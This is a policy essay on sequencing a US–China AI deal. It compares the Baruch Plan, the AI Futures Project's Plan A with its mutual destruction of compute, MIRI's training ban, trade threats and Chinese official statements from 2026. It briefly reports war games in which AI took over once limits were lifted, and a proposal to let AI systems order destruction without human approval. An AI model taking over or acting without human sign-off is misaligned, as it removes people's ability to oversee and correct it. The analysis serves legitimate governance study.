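These replies weaken the claim that sabotage would reliably stop a leader, but a bid for dominance is still risky. A rival that expects permanent defeat may gamble on an attack even at poor odds, and an unclear threshold for attack makes a mistaken one more likely. Even a moderate risk of sabotage strengthens the case for going first. In the earlier payoff example, a one-in-four chance that sabotage and retaliation leave the leader with 20 instead of 60 would cut the value of racing to 50 and lower the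 leader's threshold for going first from 80 percent to 60 percent.

### When would the leader hand anything over?

Baruch promised the American handover and set a condition for it, but he gave no date. The table covers the same points for the newer proposals.

| Proposal | What rivals would receive | Date | Test | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch, 1946 | Disposal of American bombs, and plants under an international authority | None | Controls in effective operation and punishments in place | For the treaty to settle |
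| Entente, 2024 | A share of AI's benefits | None | Giving up the competition with democracies | None named |
| Anthropic's *2028* | Talks on AI safety | None | None | None named |
| Coalition, June 2026 | Chips, economic benefits and a common defence | None | The coalition's standards | None named |
| Global coordination, as Amodei restated it in November 2026 | Coordination on safety, with export controls still in place | None | None | None named |

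The coalition is closest to the Baruch Plan, because a country could in principle read the standards and try to meet them. The existing members would presumably decide whether it had met them, which puts an applicant in the position Moscow feared in 1946, when the commission's majority wanted to certify each stage.

None of the newer proposals in the table promises that the leader will give up its capability. They are vaguer than Baruch's about timing partly because a government that plans only to hold talks has no handover to schedule. Anthropic rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line and describes it as an ongoing contest for advantage. That may be realistic, but it leaves no point at which the leader would be far enough ahead to start sharing.

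Neither Anthropic's policy paper nor Amodei's essay includes a treaty schedule. It would be unfair to expect one, since Amodei, unlike Baruch, does not speak for the US government and cannot commit it to anything. But the omission matters if Washington adopts the strategy. Anthropic gives a year by which America should have a commanding lead, and China would reasonably want to know what happens to that lead afterwards.

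## Should an AI leader let its rivals catch up early?

A leader could instead give up part of its lead early, in return for a deal that limits both sides. The AI Futures Project recommends this in Plan A, published on 9 July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's premise is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The United States would sign the deal while still ahead, then let Chinese and other foreign companies reach the frontier.

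In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo said that under his plan the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. Companies would publish how they train their models, but not the weights. A Chinese company could use the published methods to train a similar model on its own chips, but it could not copy the finished American model.

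Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and hopes it would persuade China to sign. The United States would also give up less than it would in a race. If AI can rapidly improve itself, a company six months ahead might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. Plan A bans such an intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo argues that without one, nobody could use a six-month lead to take over the world. So the ban has to be working before the leader publishes its secrets.

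### From chip control to a shared ceiling

In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029 and start by taking joint control of new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, they tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both countries help audit the factories.

They also have to find the chips that already exist, which Plan A estimates is about 98.5 percent achievable. Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could ruin this step even if both sides wanted a deal. The Chinese government may not know where all its smuggled chips are, and Washington would suspect the missing ones were in a secret project. He would therefore either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them.

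Training stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers fit existing data centers with equipment that lets them serve customers but not run large training jobs. Kokotajlo says the pause could start without the equipment because inspectors could visit the data centers and check that the chips were cold and switched off, so the leader would not have to wait for the controls to be finished, as it would under Baruch's formula. But the chips would earn nothing while they were idle, and Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme to build the new system would take 6 to 18 months. The United States would lose the most income because it has most of the chips.

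Training resumes in new data centers that both countries can audit. These centers publish logs of their research as it happens, so foreign governments and rival companies can spot a dangerous experiment immediately. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, who could miss what happened between visits or mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research.

The two governments also set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it for both sides at the same rate. They pause raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, and allow superintelligence in 2040. If researchers still don't know how to make superintelligence safe by then, the pause continues.

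The table shows what each side has given up at each point.

| Point reached | Given up by the United States | Given up by China | Can they take it back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint control of new chips | Its sole say over who may buy the best chips | The chance to build up a secret supply | Yes |
| Existing chips located | The secrecy of its data centers | The secrecy of its data centers, including any with smuggled chips | No |
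| Training paused | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up by itself | Yes, by restarting |
| Research published | Its lead in algorithms | Its own research secrets | No |
| New data centers within the rival's reach | Safe control of its new compute | Safe control of its new compute | Only by rebuilding elsewhere |
| Shared ceiling | The right to pull ahead | The right to overtake | Yes, by leaving the deal |

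The plan's order of steps protects the leader more than its generosity suggests. According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, countries first declare their compute and stop training, then negotiate for a long time before they resume training under full transparency. American companies therefore publish their methods only after inspectors can watch most Chinese chips. Baruch's plan for atomic control also left the sharing of know-how until late.

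But Plan A requires more of the leader at the start than the Baruch Plan did. Inspectors enter American and Chinese data centers at the same time, and American training stops too. The AI Futures Project also wrote short scenarios without a deal, in which the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

### Data centers as hostages

Both countries keep building data centers under Plan A, so a race would be faster if the deal later collapsed. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because it would have so much more compute.

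His team's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the data centers the other has built since the deal began. Each country's chips could be designed to stop working without regular codes from the other. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, while China built its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, though the staff would probably destroy the chips first. Attacking sites in a third country should be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers in Virginia.

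The sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe needs no agreement, because rivals would attack a dangerous project wherever they could reach it. Under Plan A, the two sides deliberately make themselves easy to attack. The data centers work as hostages because a rival can only switch them off and so has little use for them.

The new data centers cannot serve as hostages at first, however, because they do not yet exist. If the deal collapsed in its first year, the United States would still know where China's chips were. If it collapsed a few years later, the United States could not take back the algorithms it had published, even if both sides destroyed every new data center.

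### Would anyone destroy the data centers?

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought doubts that the threat would work. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

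The other side would have to notice the breach, decide what to do and destroy the data centers in that time. The cheating side might have disabled the shutdown codes and prepared to defend its sites. It could also copy its new model elsewhere before the attack, which would give it a head start when both sides rebuilt.

Davidson worries most that the victim of a breach would decide not to punish it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the victim from carrying out the punishment, because the cheat would destroy the victim's data centers in return. Chip factories and robot-run industry would also have to be within the rival's reach, or the cheat could quickly replace what it had lost. Davidson thinks carrying out the threat could therefore mean destroying most of the physical economy.

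His figures also suggest that the hostages would protect the leader better than the follower. In his scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Each country also keeps a reserve that the other cannot destroy, and the American reserve is ten times the size of China's, the same ratio as before the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the new data centers on both sides, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth, so China might prefer to race with what it had. If China cheated, the same destruction would restore the American advantage, so an American threat to destroy the data centers would be easier to believe.

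Kokotajlo replies that destruction should be expensive, so that governments use it only to stop something worse and never in a dispute over tariffs. A country that expected to be conquered as a result of a rival's project would accept that expense, but one that was only uneasy might let the project go ahead. He accepts that this could end badly, but thinks it would be safer than the present race because scientists would have had several more years to study the systems.

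That answer is fair for an obvious bid for dominance but weaker for an ambiguous project, because the victim might spend several days deciding and the explosion could be over by then. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm much more dangerous.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman says that vulnerable data centers could cause a crisis. Unlike a country with a secure second-strike force, an owner that expects to lose its data centers has a reason to act first. Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and overlooks their interests as sovereign states. Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place, and many would welcome the money and influence. But a host that can switch off a superpower's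 data centers becomes a third party to every dispute, and both sides would have to trust it.

Davidson would rather stop building chips and data centers, and let algorithms improve slowly. If that turned out to be dangerous, the two sides could switch to building more compute, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to demolish data centers they already had. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra compute could also make it practical to use safer but less efficient methods. Stopping construction would probably appeal less to China, because it would preserve the large American lead in compute.

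### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Plan A details how to watch and destroy data centers but has very little on how governments should settle a disagreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong essay, calls this half a deal.

The essay quotes an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Such AI would be very valuable commercially but would undermine safety tests done before a model's release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

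The critic argues that international agreements exist largely to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for disputes so that the stronger country does not simply win. A government about to put its economy at a rival's mercy would want to know what would happen before either side used the threat. The critic also suspects that the gap exists because a procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa. The two can deadlock if only they vote, and either could lose if other countries vote too.

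Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to include, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks transparency and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement even if governments handled each dispute as it arose.

The critic still objected that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who often disagree. Governments might therefore fail to use the threat against a real danger, or use it for some unrelated reason. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, for instance, China might gain by destroying everyone's. China might also fear that an unstable American president would destroy them on a whim.

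Kokotajlo is probably right that bargaining with good information is safer than racing in secret. But the missing procedure is a serious problem for the order of steps, because the shared ceiling rises only when somebody decides that the next level is safe. Each increase therefore requires a judge, and Moscow and Washington could not agree on a judge in 1946.

### Does full transparency ask too much?

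Kokotajlo thinks full research transparency is probably the part of Plan A least likely to happen. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would be enough. Under full transparency, companies would lose trade secrets, and the government might owe them compensation.

It is harder to judge how much the United States would give up by publishing its AI companies' algorithms. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was not such a big concession at the moment, because he assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the companies. If he is right, the United States would lose little by publishing, but China would also have little reason to sign. Publication could still help China somewhat, because stolen research may arrive late or incomplete, and it would be worth more if the companies had better security.

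Davidson worries about the balance of power if the deal fails. The United States would still have more compute than China in 2040, as Kokotajlo says, but its advantage would have shrunk from tenfold to less than twofold. China would also have the latest algorithms and a stronger manufacturing industry, and could win a new race. Destroying the new data centers would restore the American lead in compute but not in algorithms.

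Terms that make the plan more attractive to China tend to make it harder for the United States to accept. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can adjust the terms. In the scenario, the United States gets a guaranteed advantage in compute in return for publishing its research, and he would accept a version that was less generous to China. That may produce a deal, but the compute guarantee would keep China permanently behind in one important respect.

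Publication would help secret projects too. In the comments on AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a*, one reader warned that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to limit advanced research to vetted scientists, with Chinese and American researchers working in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about any such algorithm and could run it in secret. Plan A would slow the search for better algorithms, but inspecting large data centers would not help if a small one were enough to produce superhuman AI.

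The best evidence for transparency comes from war games that Kokotajlo's team has run. In one, the players limited compute without monitoring how companies used it. They made little progress on safety in several years, then a new American government lifted the limits and AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls a similar outcome in about two of roughly ten games based on Plan A. The games show how a deal could fail, but they are too few and depend too much on the organizers' assumptions to show that ordinary audits would fail in reality.

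### Stopping both sides instead

In their November 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues at MIRI openly accept that the United States would lose its technological lead. The United States and its rival would both stop advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could make it safe, rather than continue under a shared ceiling.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and that limit. Ten H100 chips could reach the lower threshold in about 12 days. Companies could keep using today's models, so the United States would still have better models at first, but it could not use its larger stock of chips to train much stronger ones. China would give up the chance to overtake the United States.

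An appendix proposes introducing the agreement in stages that build gradually on present arrangements. This gives each government time to test the other's cooperation, but also leaves more time for dangerous training before the full ban applies. Some steps have to come in a set order, since inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training until they have found most of the chips.

The draft also provides more structure for making decisions than Plan A does. The United States and China would lead an executive council that could later admit other countries, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council could still deadlock while it has only two members. Members would punish breaches with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a forbidden project if necessary.

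Under MIRI's agreement, the leader would have to stop but would not have to publish its research, and research into better algorithms would be restricted everywhere. If the agreement collapsed, China would therefore have learned less from American companies than under Plan A. But companies could still install new chips for permitted work, and the added compute might make a later race faster.

### Threatening to restrict trade

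In October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development, Goldstein and Salib proposed combining a deal between the United States and China to control the pace of development with a threat to restrict trade. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so the deal has to bind both countries.

The earlier payoff example shows why the offer and the threat might work better together. The follower needed to be 40 percent confident that the leader would finish. If the deal left the follower permanently second, completed control might be worth only 45 to it instead of 70, and it would need to be 80 percent confident. If trade restrictions lowered the value of racing from 40 to 30, the confidence it needed would fall to 40 percent for the unequal deal and 20 percent for the equal one.

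The threat helps less if China expects the restrictions to continue after an American betrayal. If that lowered the follower's payoff after a betrayal from 20 to 10, the follower would need to be 33 percent confident that the leader would keep its word before accepting the equal deal. Washington would therefore have to lift the restrictions when China did its part, and China would have to believe this in advance.

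China can also apply trade pressure to the United States. The LessWrong critic notes that China leads in producing goods such as rare earths, batteries and electrical transformers, some of which the American AI industry needs for its data centers. Retaliation would raise the economic cost to the United States of carrying out its threat, but it would also give China a way to punish the United States for stopping halfway.

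### Slowing down before the talks

Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has changed his mind about its first step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it asks China for a deal. He mainly suggests requiring them to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. They now use perhaps half for research and training, so he guesses the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The government could check compliance without looking closely at the research.

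Washington would then ask China to do something similar. Kokotajlo thinks China would take the request more seriously from a government that had already made a real sacrifice than from one still racing. In Kydd's terms, the slowdown would be a convincing gesture if a government that only wanted to win would not risk it. The United States could cancel the rule if China refused, but it could not recover the lost time.

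The risk looks manageable. If the United States slowed to half speed, a six-month lead would last a year, and longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American work. Kokotajlo suggests allowing about four weeks to negotiate a Chinese slowdown, so the United States could find out whether China would respond and still have most of its lead.

The table compares the proposals, with Kokotajlo's new first step shown separately.

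| Proposal and step | Who moves first | What secures the move | If the deal breaks at this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's domestic limits | The United States | It can cancel the limits | It resumes full speed with a smaller lead |
| Plan A: chips located and training paused | Both together | Inspection; either side can restart | The race resumes, and each side knows where most of the other's chips are |
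| Plan A: research published | Both, but American companies have more to reveal | Monitoring of most chips | China keeps the algorithms and the United States keeps its lead in compute |
| Plan A: new data centers built and ceiling raised | Both together | Each can destroy the other's new data centers | Both return to their earlier compute, or neither carries out the threat and a much faster race begins |
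| Scher and colleagues: chips located and monitored | Both, in stages | Inspection and each country's own intelligence | Each side keeps its chips but has revealed where they are |
| Scher and colleagues: training limits in force | Both together | Sanctions, and disruption of forbidden projects | Both resume training, possibly with more chips |
| Goldstein and Salib: before a deal | The United States makes the offer and the threat | American trade restrictions | Both lose trade and the race continues |
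| Goldstein and Salib: mutual pacing | Both together | The United States can restrict trade again; China can retaliate | The race resumes, probably with less trade |

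## What would China accept as the country behind?

Most of the AI proposals described so far come from Americans, and each depends on a guess about what China would accept. Chinese officials have not published a schedule of who should do what first, but they have said publicly what they want from AI governance, mainly an end to restrictions on technology, an equal say in the rules, and help for developing countries.

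### What Beijing asks for

In October 2023, a year after Washington began to limit sales of advanced AI chips, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. That principle is hard to reconcile with Amodei's coalition, whose members would have to meet standards on civil liberties at home.

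At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with broad proposals on computing infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards and the role of the United Nations. Its safety proposals were for governments to assess risks, test systems and exchange information about threats. None of these proposals would limit how powerful a model anyone may train. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that the shortage of AI chips was an obstacle to progress, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

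A year later Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, said AI must always be under human control. In the next sentence he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He linked the two with "in the meantime", so he was asking for relief from restrictions alongside safety measures and did not make it a precondition.

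China requests capacity building for other countries, meaning training and equipment for those with little AI of their own. In the same speech Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. An American offer of such help would therefore do little for China directly. Of the three requests, an American negotiator could meet those for access to chips and equal standing.

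### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, which puts the headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States did not sign. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

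WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its published aims don't include inspecting data centers or limiting training, so it is far from the authority that Lilienthal's consultants designed in 1946. But it gives China a forum where the leader has no vote. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the principle behind it at the launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

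That principle is hard to reconcile with a deal between Washington and Beijing, which would be governance by two countries. China has pursued both at once. If it proposed WAICO as the judge of whether a step was complete, Washington would have the same objection that Moscow had to the UNAEC, that most members sided with the other power.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Before the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two AI risks needed the leaders' attention, weaponization and runaway AI. Xi's opening remarks were more general. He asked whether the two countries could escape the "Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of rising and established powers to end up at war, and called on them to be "partners, not rivals". Both statements appear in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*,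 a Townhall column by Mark Beall, who was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy.

The September meeting in Washington produced the clearest agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same dialogue and channel, but calls both "AI" and mentions no agreement on the name.

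Neither government explained in any detail what the channel was for. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel like this could still matter for sequencing, because a government that reports its own accidents gives up a little secrecy. But neither government has to make that concession unless the agreement requires specific reports.

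The accounts diverged more after the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

China's official account includes no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The agency's longer Chinese-language report, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but doesn't mention military AI. Bessent gave his version in a television interview, not a written statement.

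| Point | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular talks on AI, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Use of the term "super intelligence", September | Agreed | Absent; the official list uses "AI" |
| Human control of AI, November | Agreed for major military action, according to Bessent | A general aim that Xi stated, with no mention of military use |

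Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since his version is close to what Xi said about human control. But only one side has announced this spoken understanding, so the other has nothing to breach. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work. Xi and President Joe Biden had set a firmer precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that a human being should make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, describes that agreement as a brief, non-binding joint statement.

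### Has either side offered to give anything up?

Both governments promised to talk, but none of the September or November statements commits either one to give up a specific AI capability or open a particular site. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in September, though it cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

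In public, China has sounded keener on restraint than the United States. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. In 1946 the United States made an official offer, which the Soviet Union answered. In 2026 the detailed offers came from American companies, researchers and essayists, so China had no official proposal to accept or refuse. Xi also gave up little by calling for human control, because his calls did not include any limit that would bind a Chinese company.

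Meanwhile, Washington was tightening the restrictions that China most wanted lifted. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. A month earlier, China had proposed its own export controls on some AI technologies.

Some American advisers would tighten controls and negotiate at the same time. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. It also wanted the government to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. The preparation would be useful whatever happened to the controls, but China would be helping build an inspection system without knowing whether it would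 get any chips in return.

Access to chips may also be worth less to China than American negotiators assume. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If so, its companies were passing up better hardware than they could get at home.

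Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York research and cultural organization, gave one possible explanation in an Associated Press report, saying that each country wants to be sure the other cannot establish a "tech chokepoint" over it. A licence to buy chips doesn't remove a chokepoint, because Washington can withdraw the licence. China might therefore want something harder to reverse, such as chipmaking equipment, which is also what American supporters of export controls would least like to sell.

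### How Beijing answered the call to slow down

Amodei published his pacing essay on 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi met Trump at the White House. The timing was bad for a Chinese audience because that week American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

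The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and saying all parties should work together. Global Times, a state newspaper, said the essay looked like an argument about global safety but was full of measures to contain China. In the quotes carried by ABC News, neither response rejected slower development itself. Both were hostile to the terms, under which American companies would slow down only as far as their lead allowed while China stayed short of chips.

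The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official could therefore doubt that Washington would slow down even if Beijing agreed to.

Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to the best compute. Amodei would presumably answer that both countries lose if somebody loses control of an AI system, so China should cooperate for its own sake. That is a reasonable argument for sharing safety methods and reporting accidents, but a weaker one for accepting a limit on training, which would take away China's chance to catch up.

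The responses quoted abroad came mostly from ministries and state media, not from the companies that would have had to slow down. In March 2024, several Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had already joined Western colleagues in Beijing in calling for red lines that AI should not cross. One was that no AI system should improve itself without human approval, which is close to the danger that worried Amodei. The leading Chinese laboratories have also signed a voluntary safety pledge, according to China Focus, but promising to test models for dangerous abilities does not oblige them to train weaker ones.

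The concern extends beyond scientists to the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, who has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. That could mean limits on dangerous systems, but it could equally mean tighter political control over the output of Chinese models.

### Restraint in exchange for parity, or a reason to wait?

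The evidence from Beijing supports two readings. The first is that China wants parity and would accept limits in exchange for it. The second is that China expects to catch up anyway and gains by letting the talks drag on.

The first reading fits what Beall heard in May from Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists. They complained about export controls, then limits on renting compute abroad, then American blacklists of Chinese companies, always in that order. After that they asked to move the conversation from competition to "managed risk". Beall took this as a sign that American pressure was working. It could also be an opening position in a negotiation, in which China lists what it wants and then says what it is willing to discuss. The identical order suggests they were using agreed talking points, which are better evidence of the official line than of what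 anyone privately wanted.

The second reading fits the low demand for H200s. China Focus argues that export controls left Beijing to choose between indefinite American dominance and self-sufficiency, and that it chose self-sufficiency. A country that has made that choice has less reason to make concessions for access. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models would also encourage it to wait.

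Waiting looks much less attractive to China if chips decide the outcome. Anthropic cites estimates that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. But Chinese leaders will act on their own forecast, and they may be more optimistic about Huawei than Anthropic is.

A remark in Beall's column suggests another reason for reluctance. He told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is a single anecdote about an unnamed person, in an opinion column by someone who wants tighter export controls. The speaker may have meant that a weaker power should not accept limits alongside a stronger one, or may just have been joking. Arms control was hardly the main cause of the Soviet collapse.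 Still, if the view is common in Beijing, Americans who offer the Cold War as a model are reminding China that the country that was behind collapsed.

China's cool response to the American proposals doesn't settle which reading is right, because a follower would probably refuse under either one. In the earlier payoff example, a follower that values racing at 40 would accept permanent second place, worth 45 to it, only if it was at least 80 percent confident that the leader would finish. A follower that expects to catch up, and so values racing at 50, would refuse however confident it was.

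Washington would learn more by offering an equal deal, worth 70. The first follower would need 40 percent confidence to accept and the second 60 percent, so at 50 percent only the first would accept. Goldstein and Salib's proposal for mutual pacing is closer to an equal deal than Amodei's, but no American government had offered one by early December 2026.

The Soviet Union stated its terms more definitely in 1946 than China has on AI. It published a draft treaty with an order of steps and a deadline, whereas China has published principles and complaints.

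There is very little public evidence of what China's leaders would accept, and most of it is prepared speeches, official summaries of meetings, and foreigners' second-hand reports of conversations. In Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen, Xi has called for human control of AI, so he evidently wants people to associate China with it. He has not said publicly how much Chinese capability he would give up for it, or what he would want from the United States first.
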